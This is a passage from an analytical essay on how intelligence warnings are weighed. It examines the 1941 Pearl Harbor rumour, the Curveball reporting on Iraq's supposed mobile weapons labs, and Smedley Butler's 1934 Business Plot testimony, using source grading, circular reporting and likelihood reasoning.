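On 27 January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, telegraphed Washington about a rumour that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii. Naval intelligence officers forwarded the rumour to the fleet, noting that they did not believe it. On 7 December Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the base, killing about 2,400 Americans and bringing the United States into the Second World War. The case is one of the best-known missed warnings, and enough documents survive to trace most of the rumour's route.

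### From a valet in Tokyo to the Pacific Fleet

In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1941) reported in a few lines that a diplomatic colleague had heard "from many quarters, including a Japanese one" of a planned mass attack on Pearl Harbor in case of "trouble" between Japan and the United States. The colleague thought the plan far-fetched, but he told a member of Grew's staff because so many sources had mentioned it.

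The colleague was Ricardo Rivera Schreiber, Peru's minister in Japan. Grew named none of Rivera Schreiber's sources, but the minister described them in a 1949 interview with the Lima newspaper El Comercio, *With the Ambassador of Peru in Italy, Doctor Ricardo Rivera Schreiber*. A Japanese interpreter at the Peruvian consulate in Yokohama, who turned out to belong to the secret police, used to visit the minister's office in Tokyo and talk to his valet. After one visit, the valet announced in great excitement that Japan would destroy the American fleet. Ten days later, after another visit, he repeated it. When the minister asked whether this would happen at San Diego, the valet said no, it would happen in the middle of the Pacific. Then a friend, Professor Yoshuda of the University of Tokyo, told the minister that Admiral Yamamoto had outlined a plan to attack Pearl Harbor and that the navy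 was rehearsing it at an island in the south.

According to this account, the "many sources" were mainly two men, and the minister had heard from one of them twice through his valet. Nothing suggests that either man had seen a plan himself, and it remains unknown who first told them.

Accounts conflict over how the rumour passed from Rivera Schreiber to Grew. Rivera Schreiber said that he telephoned Grew and told him everything in person. His widow, Kroll de Rivera Schreiber (1983), swore to a longer version in which Grew later disguised the meeting. But Max Bishop, a political officer at the embassy, remembered hearing the story from the minister. "He did not name them and I did not ask who they were," he said of the sources, in ADST's *Early Warnings of the Attack on Pearl Harbor*. The historian Gordon Prange wrote that the minister told another diplomat, Edward Crocker. *Building a Case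 for the Original "Alleged" Rumor* presents Prange's passage alongside the competing versions. Grew's telegram supports the versions in which the minister told a staff member, and Grew wrote it before anyone had a reputation to protect over the matter.

Bishop tried to check the tip by asking American reporters in Tokyo, and according to ADST his contacts confirmed it. Grew noted in his diary that there was "a lot of talk around town" about such an attack, so the contacts may have confirmed only that they had heard the rumour too, which would make this circular reporting.

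The State Department passed the telegram to the navy, where Arthur McCollum of naval intelligence dictated a letter on 31 January. Jules James signed the letter, which went to the commander of the Pacific Fleet dated 1 February. In it, titled *Rumored Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor*, James and McCollum (1941) repeated the rumour and added that naval intelligence "places no credence in these rumors". They wrote that, judging by where Japan's forces were and what they were doing, no move against Pearl Harbor "appears imminent or planned for in the foreseeable future".

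The report changed as it was passed on. In Grew's telegram the plan seemed fantastic, which may mean only that it was very daring. In the navy's version the minister considered the *rumours* fantastic, which sounds as though he did not believe them. By 1949 Rivera Schreiber also had the order of events wrong. He told El Comercio that the admiral at Pearl Harbor had received the warning and replied after nine days that it was only a rumour, but Washington had dismissed it before the admiral saw it.

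### The grade it deserved

The minister would have rated an F on the Admiralty Code, the grade for an untested source. Grew knew him socially and presumably thought him honest, but the minister had no record with the Americans as a source on the Japanese navy. The story fitted Japan's past conduct, since Japan had opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. A fair grade for the report was therefore F3, where the 3 means "possibly true".

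The names of the sources would have been useful mainly because the embassy could have found out more about the interpreter and the professor. In the account his widow swore to, Rivera Schreiber said he trusted the servant because earlier tips had come true. His one example was a forecast of the pact between Japan and the Soviet Union. The two countries signed that pact in April 1941, more than two months after the warning, so the forecast could not have supported the rumour in January.

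"No credence" is closer to a 5 than a 3, and McCollum's reason does not support it. He was right that ship movements showed no imminent attack, but they can't show whether an admiral has drawn up a plan. The rumour was also about what Japan would do if relations broke down, and a fleet in port in January was no evidence about that. An official could have seen both problems at the time, without knowing about the attack in December.

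### A leak or a coincidence

Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, proposed attacking Pearl Harbor in a letter to the navy minister on 7 January 1941, twenty days before Grew's telegram. The Naval General Staff opposed the idea for months and agreed only in October. Strictly speaking, the claim that the Japanese military "planned" the attack was premature when Grew reported it, because the attack was still one admiral's proposal, but the claim later came true.

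The closeness of the dates may suggest a leak, and some later testimony supports that idea. Schuler, a former State Department officer, recalled a fuller despatch from Grew that arrived a few days after the telegram. He described it 45 years afterwards in a memorandum, *Despatch Warning About Japan's Plan to Attack Pearl Harbor* (1986). By his account, the despatch traced the story to the valet, whose brother worked in Japanese naval intelligence and had access to documents about Yamamoto's plan. Schuler said the despatch had vanished from the files. He also remembered its last sentence, in which the embassy placed "no credence" in the report. McCollum's letter uses the same wording, so Schuler may have merged the two documents in memory.

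The details that would prove a leak all first appear years later, and some of them are wrong. Japanese pilots did not train for the raid until the second half of 1941, so no carrier can have been rehearsing it in January. The professor is also supposed to have mentioned "suicide aviators", whom Japan did not organise until 1944. The one detail recorded in January 1941, that Japan would use all its military forces, fits the real plan badly, because Yamamoto wanted a raid by carriers while most of the army and navy went south.

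People gossiping in Tokyo could have thought of such an attack without a leak, just as Frank Knox, the US Secretary of the Navy, did. On 24 January, three days before the telegram, Knox wrote to the Secretary of War that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. *Index of Exhibits*, the list of documents from the congressional hearings, shows that the army sent a copy of the letter to its commander in Hawaii on 7 February.

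Coincidence is therefore the likelier explanation, though nobody can rule out a leak. This makes the rumour weak evidence, even though it came true. Suppose, with invented figures, that such talk would reach an embassy 60% of the time if a plan existed and 40% of the time if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An official who had already put the chance of a plan at 20%, for Knox's reasons, should have raised it to about 27%. Knox's argument was the strongest for defending the base, and it did not depend on the Peruvian minister.

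### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the classic explanation of why such warnings fail. She called a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the much larger body of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it *noise*. In her view, American officials had plenty of signals before the attack, but the signals were scattered among offices and surrounded by evidence for other possibilities, such as an attack on the Soviet Union or a move into South-East Asia. Officials interpreted each new item according to what they already expected. The signals stood out after the attack because people then knew which ones to look for.

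Much of this noise was accurate. Japan was preparing to invade Malaya and the Philippines, and evidence of those preparations drew attention away from Hawaii. The hearings' exhibits include naval messages about separate 1941 alerts over the Kra Peninsula and the Dutch East Indies. Hawaii had also had an alarm in June 1940, when the War Department ordered its forces there to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific. They stayed on alert for weeks without seeing an enemy.

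No one counted the rumours, so it is impossible to know how many like Grew's turned out false. Those that resembled the attack were much more likely to survive in the record, because nobody had a comparable reason to write up a rumour about an attack on Panama. Eleven days after the attack, for example, an army intelligence office in Baltimore forwarded a report that a senator named Gillett had warned officials three weeks earlier of what was going to happen. The U.S. Army's *Reports of Rumors Concerning Japanese Attack on Hawaii* (1941) describes this as "information of undetermined reliability, source usually reliable", which would be B6 on the later NATO scale.

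Wohlstetter's account of warnings lost in noise explains why the rumour was forgotten by November better than it explains why McCollum dismissed it in January. In January the rumour reached the right office, which replied within four days but reasoned badly.

Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous and leaders often discount even good analysis. Reforms don't remove the problem, because each one has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, for instance, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. Betts thought small improvements were possible, but he advised governments to prepare for surprise as well, since some warnings will always fail.

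He is persuasive about the raid as a whole. Even a careful reading of Grew's telegram could not have yielded a date, because in January there was none. But the inevitability of some failures doesn't show that this one was inevitable, or that every part of it was. Someone could have corrected the errors in McCollum's letter in minutes, without raising an alarm anywhere.

### What officials could have done

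Bishop did not ask the minister who his sources were or how they knew. The easiest check would have been for him or Grew to go back the next day and ask. The answer might well have lowered their opinion of the story, but they would have known to listen for anything more from the interpreter or the professor.

Precautions were harder in January because nobody could tell how long they would have to last. Suppose an alert does 1 unit of harm a day, whether or not an attack comes, and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if one did. A ten-month alert is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 30%, compared with about 3% for a one-month alert. Long alerts also wear out crews and aircraft, and the navy had too few patrol planes to search every direction from Hawaii for long. When Bishop passed through Honolulu on his way home, naval officers told him they were flying patrols from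 dawn to dusk. Bishop spent much of the year urging more flights and felt like the boy who cried wolf.

By late November the rumour's condition was nearly met. On 27 November the navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo among the likely targets. According to American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025), just before the attack Washington expected war at any moment and had lost track of four Japanese carriers. McCollum had dismissed the rumour on the basis of ship movements, but these no longer supported his view.

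American codebreakers were also reading reports on the fleet from Japan's consulate in Honolulu. The naval history *Pearl Harbor* prints one that listed the ships in harbour on 16 January. Its translation is dated 31 January, the day McCollum dictated his letter. Such reports became more frequent as December approached. They were independent of the minister's sources, but they corroborated the rumour only weakly because Japan's consulates watched ships in other ports as well.

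No one person had all of this information. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, from a later naval inquiry, records that Washington based some of its warnings to Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet commander, on the intercepted messages but did not send him the messages themselves. Grew never saw them either, according to his testimony in NSA's *Extract from Mr. Grews Testimony in the Pearl Harbor Committee*. The embassy could reach the minister, Washington had the intercepts, and Kimmel had a letter telling him to disregard the rumour. There is no sign that anyone withdrew or revised that letter before the attack. A note on the file would have been enough to prompt a review of the letter if relations with Japan broke down.

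### What hindsight adds

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In an experiment Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told a supposed outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not told, even when asked to ignore it.

The rumour also changed as it was retold. When the State Department published Grew's telegram in January 1943, the newspaper report *White Book Issued* said he had cabled that the Japanese "were planning" a surprise attack. It left out the unnamed colleague, the many quarters and the word "fantastic". Grew's diary entry was itself published in two versions. In his 1944 book it ends with "Of course I informed our government", but in his 1952 memoirs it ends with a guess that "the boys in Hawaii are not precisely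 asleep".

It is fair to blame McCollum for treating the position of ships as evidence about plans, and his office for leaving the dismissal in place after the ships had disappeared. Blaming him for not believing the rumour, or Kimmel for not keeping the fleet on full alert from February, relies on hindsight. Kimmel's later defence is weaker than it looks. He testified in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack on Pearl Harbor, but the Army Pearl Harbor Board replied in *Critical Period* that his own agreements with the army showed air attack to be the principal concern.

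The army could have taken some precautions in those last days without extra aircraft. It had parked its planes wing to wing to protect them from sabotage, which made them easy targets from the air, and it could have spread them out again. It could also have told the officers on watch what to look for. Shortly after seven on the morning of the attack, two soldiers at the Opana radar station on Oahu picked up a large formation coming in from the north. The lieutenant who took their call thought it was a flight of American bombers due that morning and told them not to worry.

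## Curveball and Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories

An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American intelligence agencies relied mainly on his word when they judged that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, and the United States invaded Iraq the following month. The CIA did not get to question Curveball until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May.

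President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, traces the affair almost meeting by meeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee had finished its own inquiry in July 2004. It found, according to Kerr (2004) in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, that the agencies' main judgements about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting".

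### How the story travelled

Curveball is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, who had studied chemical engineering in Baghdad and flew to Munich in November 1999. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on the laboratories himself. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, his main claims were that Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three of them had begun production. He also said he was present in 1998 when an accident at one site killed 12 workers.

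He spoke partly through an Arabic interpreter and partly in broken English and German. The BND wrote up the interviews in German and gave them to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from human sources. Once translated into English, the reports went to analysts across the US government, mainly to WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence. The BND would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to talk to them.

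Al-Janabi made up the story, so it was not a translation error. But an analyst who had only an English version of a German summary could not tell whether al-Janabi had hesitated or whether an interviewer had suggested the answer. On 24 January 2003, twelve days before Powell's speech, the CIA was still asking the Germans for a transcript of the questions and answers.

Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agencies' language grew firmer as they passed his claims on:

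| Date | Where the wording appeared | Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Intelligence estimates | Iraq *could* have them |
| December 2000 | Special Intelligence Report | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC report | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
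| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" them (high confidence) |

Curveball's reports stopped in September 2001, so the firmer wording of autumn 2002 was not based on anything new from him. The WMD Commission calls this *layering*, meaning that analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, was the last layer before Powell's speech. Powell held up a vial of powder during the speech to show how little of a biological weapon could kill thousands. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that Powell's claim about Iraq's stockpiles of such weapons rested mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

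### Why nobody checked him

Officials at Defense HUMINT told investigators that the service was only a "conduit". They believed it was up to the analysts who read the reports to judge the source, and that the source was validated if the analysts believed the information. But analysts in Washington could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically possible. Somebody had to investigate al-Janabi himself to learn whether he had really held the job he described.

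Curveball deserved an F for reliability on the Admiralty Code. A source builds a record only when somebody finds out whether his reports are true, and nobody had confirmed the central claim in any of Curveball's hundred reports. His story fit Iraq's past conduct, because Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. Its credibility was therefore a 3, "possibly true", which made the full grade F3, the same as for the Tokyo rumour.

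The Estimate instead described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he himself was reliable.

Some of the checks that exposed al-Janabi were impossible while Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq. In 2003 analysts interviewed his former supervisors, friends and relatives in Baghdad and learned that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Travel records later confirmed that he was abroad when the 12 workers supposedly died. But an official in 2000 could still have asked what he stood to gain. A CIA officer observed in December 2002 that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement, and that his reporting declined once he had the German equivalent of a green card. The CIA later concluded that he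 had probably lied to win asylum. In 2011 he told a newspaper that he had lied to bring down the regime.

### Technical detail as proof

WINPAC's analysts trusted al-Janabi largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. A CIA memo of 20 December 2002 listed as one reason to believe him that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design, and added "it works". Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, questioned that claim in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*. Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that Leitenberg eventually concluded that nobody had built a replica or produced any biological agent with one. The contractors had apparently made only drawings.

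Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. A trained chemical engineer can describe a workable plant whether or not his government has built one, so a sound design has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the plant exists.

Some of al-Janabi's details were also publicly available. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes an account of a meeting at which an analyst said she had confirmed many of them on the Internet. A CIA operations officer retorted that al-Janabi had found them there too.

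Details that can be proved wrong are more useful, and al-Janabi had supplied one when he described the route that the trailers took in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across that route. The analysts set the problem aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

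Analysts had some reason to suspect a trick, because Iraq had deceived them before the 1991 Gulf War and they had badly underestimated its weapons programmes. But they assumed deception whenever evidence was missing, so a failed search could not lower their confidence. When satellites failed to find a mobile facility that another informant had reported, analysts assumed that Iraq had hidden it. A CIA memo cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden".

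### Confirmation that was not independent

The Estimate attributed the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball's reports, the agencies had one report each from three other people:

| Source | What happened to the report |
|---|---|
| An asylum seeker, June 2001 | He took back his claim in October 2003. Defense HUMINT did not explain why and never withdrew the report. |
| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again that July. |
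| An unidentified person reporting through a foreign service | The foreign service never told the Americans who the person was. |

The Iraqi National Congress source should have been easy to exclude, because Defense HUMINT had issued a warning about him. But the warning was not attached to his original report, so analysts had to remember it and recognise the reporting as his. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the warning attended both meetings in early February where the CIA and Powell's staff reviewed the speech. He said nothing because he did not realise that the passage came from this source.

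Other countries' agreement also reassured the agencies. The memo of 20 December noted that several foreign services had judged Curveball credible, and that all the services at a meeting in 2001 had called his core reporting "reliable". At least one of them was also receiving his reports, and none is known to have had its own evidence of the laboratories. This was circular reporting, in which one man's story came back as the opinion of several governments. The WMD Commission thought that sharing reports in this way helped explain why Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq. Counting the services' judgments as separate evidence is the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratios of two friends who heard the same engineer.

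Repetition had a similar effect inside Washington. CIA reports often did not show whether a series of items came from one source or several, and the daily articles prepared for the president could make repeated reports from a single source look like growing confirmation. The error also spread to judgments about chemical weapons. Some analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

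After the invasion, American and allied troops found two suspicious trailers. The agencies showed al-Janabi photographs of them, and he said some parts resembled those in the laboratories he had described, so the corroboration came from the same source as the claim. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

*Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) reports Leitenberg's suggestion that the idea of mobile laboratories began with Scott Ritter, a UN inspector. In 1998 Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq of having them. If Chalabi's group passed this guess on to defectors, their testimony may have only repeated the inspectors' own suspicion. That could explain the story told by the group's fabricator, but nobody has proved it, and the CIA found no connection between the group and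 Curveball.

### The warnings inside the CIA

The first doubts arose in May 2000, when an American defence official on loan to the CIA met al-Janabi for a medical evaluation to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but al-Janabi had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

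The strongest warning came at a lunch that autumn, when Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA division responsible for dealing with the Germans, asked a German intelligence representative for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny saying so. Drumheller passed this on but thought it "no big deal". He assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

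On 19 December an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to settle the matter. One of Drumheller's senior officers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agencies should not rely on him. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A WINPAC analyst defended him just as strongly. The aide regarded the analyst as the authority on the case and played down the objections in his draft summary. The officer recalled that James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's spying operations, then told her that the judgement was for the analysts to make. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view.

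Accounts of the final days conflict:

- Drumheller said that he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft of Powell's speech and warned McLaughlin in person. He remembered McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true."
- McLaughlin remembered no such meeting and had none on his calendar. He said he would never have let the material through if anyone had raised reservations about it.
- Drumheller said that when Tenet telephoned him the night before the speech, he mentioned problems with the German reporting, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.
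- Tenet agreed that he had called, but denied that they had discussed Curveball.

Some evidence supports Drumheller's account. His senior officer remembered him describing the conversation with McLaughlin shortly afterwards, and Pavitt remembered hearing about it from him. Because both heard it from Drumheller, their recollections support his having told the story at the time but don't confirm that McLaughlin received the warning. The commission took no sworn testimony and declined to assign personal blame. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, though perhaps without the detail that made them serious, and it found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell.

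The warning was a second-hand report too. It went from the German representative to Drumheller, then to his staff, then to McLaughlin's aide, and it became milder when people wrote it down or took it to their superiors. Al-Janabi's own claims, by contrast, had been stated with more certainty as they were passed up. Many of those who knew about his problems did not know how much depended on him, and some who did know said they had not heard about the problems. WINPAC's analysts knew about his problems and how much depended on him, and still believed him.

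### What the false alarm cost

By the time American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, the war had killed nearly 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and had cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars. How much of this to attribute to Curveball depends on what would have happened without him.

Curveball probably did not cause the decision to invade. *The Dots Never Existed*, a press article from July 2004, reports that when the defence official who had met him read Powell's draft and protested, a CIA superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". That was one official's opinion, but a senior intelligence officer told the commission that analysts writing the Estimate were also increasingly convinced that war was inevitable. Without Curveball, the government would still have had its claims about nuclear and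 chemical weapons, though the chemical case would have been weaker.

Curveball mattered more to the public argument. McLaughlin's aide acknowledged that without him the biological case had one other human source, "but not much more". Congress authorised the use of force in the same month that the agencies issued the Estimate. *Iraq War 'Waged On False Intelligence'* (Left, 2004) reported that Senator Jay Rockefeller, the vice chairman of the Senate committee, later said Congress would not have authorised force had it known the truth. Rockefeller was speaking of the intelligence as a whole, and his claim cannot be tested.

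The expectation of war may also have influenced the intelligence. The commission found no evidence that political pressure changed any analyst's judgement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank in Washington, argued that the sudden shift in the 2002 Estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence from policymakers' views. Analysts told the commission that they leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and some believed that managers would not welcome dissent. Such a climate can sway analysts without any order, so the two positions are largely compatible. The commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could not say whether they would have gone to war without it.

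An official who thought the laboratories probably existed had less drastic options than war. UN inspectors were back in Iraq, and on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech, they visited the site al-Janabi had described. They found that the wall was permanent and that the warehouse held seed-processing equipment. A quiet check like this is an appropriate response to a weak report, and its result was available more than five weeks before the invasion.

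The CIA was slow to correct the mistake. By the end of October 2003, analysts working in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but CIA headquarters continued to support him, partly because managers feared disowning him and then discovering that he had been right. One analyst who pressed the point had to leave WINPAC after his director accused him of "making waves". Another, who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons judgements, also had to leave.

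### The rules that followed

Intelligence agencies soon changed some of their practices. Defense HUMINT began attaching fabrication notices to the original reports, the CIA began describing its sources more fully, and agencies now had to review the reliability of the sources they supplied for a National Intelligence Estimate.

The broadest reform was Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for written analysis across the American intelligence agencies. The standards date from 2007 and were revised in January 2015, according to *Objectivity* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which was created after the September 11 attacks to oversee the agencies. The first of nine rules on analytic method in ODNI's *ICD 203* requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The factors it lists include the source's access, motivation,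 possible bias and expertise, and whether anyone has validated the source. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires enough information for readers to find the underlying sources and judge their scope and quality.

Under these rules, the 2002 Estimate should have stated that its judgement rested almost entirely on one asylum seeker, that the CIA had been unable to question him, and that nobody had verified his access. Powell's staff, who spent days trying to remove weak material from the speech, would then have known what to ask about. The rules would have helped WINPAC's analysts less, since they had already seen most of the warnings and explained them away. Analysts also cannot accurately describe a source's validation if the collectors have not attempted it and do not say so, as happened with Defense HUMINT.

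There is little evidence on whether the directive has improved judgements. At the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020), experts from government, business and universities agreed that its underlying ideas apply well beyond the intelligence agencies, but they were giving professional opinions, not test results. A test would compare the accuracy of similar assessments written with and without the standards, or at least check whether readers given a full source description become less confident in a claim like Curveball's.

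## Two reports of planned coups: Washington in 1934 and Ankara in 2016

Western agencies had about three years to check Curveball's claims before the invasion of Iraq, but officials who hear of a planned coup may have months or only an afternoon. In November 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired general of the US Marine Corps, told a congressional committee that a bond salesman had asked him to lead an army of veterans against President Franklin Roosevelt's government. The affair became known as the Business Plot, and no coup attempt followed. On 15 July 2016 a Turkish army major told his country's intelligence service that other officers would seize the service's chief that night. About seven hours later, soldiers tried to overthrow the government.

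### Butler's testimony

Wikisource's *McCormack-Dickstein Committee* reproduces the committee's first public statement and much of the testimony it heard. Butler said under oath that the salesman, Gerald MacGuire of the New York brokers Grayson M.-P. Murphy & Co., first visited him around 1 July 1933. MacGuire wanted him to attend the Chicago convention of the American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, with two or three hundred men who would call for him to speak. MacGuire supplied the speech, which urged a return to the gold standard. Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold that spring, and many rich people feared that inflation would erode their fortunes.

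Butler played along to find out who was paying. He said MacGuire showed him a bank book with $42,000 in deposits and, in a Newark hotel room that September, threw $18,000 in thousand-dollar bills on the bed. Butler refused the money and demanded to meet one of the backers. Robert Sterling Clark, a rich heir Butler had known in China, then came to his house and said he would spend half his $30 million to save the other half. Butler turned him down too.

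MacGuire first talked of changing the government almost a year later. On 22 August 1934, in a Philadelphia hotel, he proposed an organisation of 500,000 veterans, modelled on one he had seen in France. With its support, a new "secretary of general affairs" would take over Roosevelt's work and leave him only ceremonial duties. MacGuire said he had $3 million to start with and could get $300 million, and he asked Butler to lead the veterans.

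Butler witnessed what MacGuire and Clark said and did in front of him, but he could only relay what he had heard about the wealthy backers' plans. Clark was the only backer he met, and by Butler's account Clark talked about gold, the convention and Butler's mortgage. The rest came from MacGuire, who had good reason to exaggerate because Butler was more likely to join a movement with rich and powerful friends. Butler suspected as much, and told the committee that MacGuire might be getting money out of Clark by promising to deliver Butler. He also said that in three years of speaking in 752 towns he had seen no sign of a movement to change the form of government.

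Butler took MacGuire seriously partly because MacGuire seemed to know about political events weeks in advance. Accurate forecasts are good evidence of access if someone records them beforehand, but Butler was recalling these afterwards. The most striking was that a new society would appear to defend the Constitution. Butler said that the American Liberty League, a group of mostly wealthy opponents of Roosevelt, appeared about two weeks later, but its founders actually announced it on 22 August, the date he gave for the conversation. MacGuire may still have had inside knowledge, because his employer, Grayson Murphy, was the League's treasurer, according to the New England Historical Society. But that would connect him to a legal pressure group, not to a coup.

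### A second witness to the same man

After the August meeting, Butler told Paul Comly French, a reporter for the Philadelphia Record and the New York Evening Post, about MacGuire, and they agreed that French should meet him. French went to MacGuire's office on 13 September, stayed for up to two hours and typed up what he had heard as soon as he left. By French's account, MacGuire said that the country needed a fascist government and repeatedly said it needed "a man on a white horse". MacGuire added that his group might go along with Roosevelt and then do with him "what Mussolini did with the ...", who had stayed on the throne without real power. He also suggested that the veterans could get weapons on credit from the Remington Arms company.

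French heard MacGuire for himself, so he was a second witness to what MacGuire was saying. Had he only written up Butler's story, his article would have been circular reporting. He was not fully independent, since Butler had told him what to expect and a reporter gains from a sensational story. He also added almost no evidence about the backers because, like the second friend who heard the same engineer, he was relying on the same source. The committee's chairman, John McCormack, suggested that MacGuire had dropped prominent names to impress French, and that French didn't know whether those people were interested. French replied that this was "precisely the impression" he had gained.

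Captain Samuel Glazier, who ran a government work camp in Maryland, testified just before Butler about a different scheme. Glazier described a man who wanted a dictatorship and said he would be the dictator himself, so Glazier is not a third witness supporting Butler's story.

### What the records could confirm

The committee, with McCormack and its vice-chairman Samuel Dickstein sitting alone, questioned MacGuire on three days. He said he had talked to Butler about the Legion and a "sound dollar", and denied the bank book, the banknotes, the speech and any plan for an organisation of veterans. The committee then compared his answers with documents:

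- A clerk from the Central Hanover Bank produced records showing that on 23 September 1933 MacGuire had paid for letters of credit with thirteen thousand-dollar bills. That was six days after the Newark meeting, and more than two years' pay at his 1934 rate. MacGuire could not remember handling such notes.
- He swore that he had been in Chicago continuously from 21 September to 8 October. The bank records put him in New York on 23 and 27 September, and a hotel bill put him in Washington on the 24th and 25th.
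- About $75,000 had passed through his hands beyond the $30,000 that Clark gave to his sound-money committee. He said that Clark had meant some of it for buying bonds, but he had bought none, and he had no receipts for the cash he claimed to have returned.
- His letters from Europe praised the Croix-de-Feu, a French veterans' league, in terms close to those Butler remembered. He had denied discussing European veterans' movements with Butler.

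The thirteen banknotes are the best of this evidence. Butler could hardly have known about a transaction at a New York bank, so if he had invented the salesman's wad of thousand-dollar bills, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the salesman had one that week. Clark also confirmed part of the story from abroad. JTA's *House Probe Committee Grills Bond Salesman in Fascist Plot* reported that he admitted he had "urged him strongly to use his influence in favor of sound money", though he denied any part in a plot.

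By Butler's dates, Clark visited him on Sunday 24 September and telephoned MacGuire at a Chicago hotel from Butler's house. But according to a hotel bill, MacGuire was in Washington that day. The bill and Butler's account would agree if the visit took place a week later. Butler said he had paid for the call, so his telephone bill might have settled the date. The committee's statement does not mention the discrepancy.

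This evidence confirms the money and the gold campaign much better than it confirms a coup. MacGuire lied or forgot a great deal, so he probably had something to hide. But he would also have had reason to hide secret payments for a stampede at a veterans' convention, which would have left the same financial records. The records are therefore far more probable if Butler was honest than if he was not, but only slightly more probable if there was a plot against Roosevelt than if there was only a lobbying campaign.

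### Why the committee left out the names

In its statement of 24 November 1934, the committee named several prominent men it saw no reason to call as witnesses, among them Thomas Lamont of the bank J.P. Morgan and John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate. It said it would take no notice of names that were "mere hearsay". JTA's *Charge Coup Fund to Wall St. Broker* reported that the statement included only testimony the committee had corroborated. The printed hearings also omitted passages, which the journalist John Spivak later published. In one, Butler said he had the impression that Davis wrote the gold speech, but could not recall whether Clark or MacGuire had told him so. In another, MacGuire claimed that the Morgan interests wanted General Douglas MacArthur, then the army's chief of staff, to lead the veterans.

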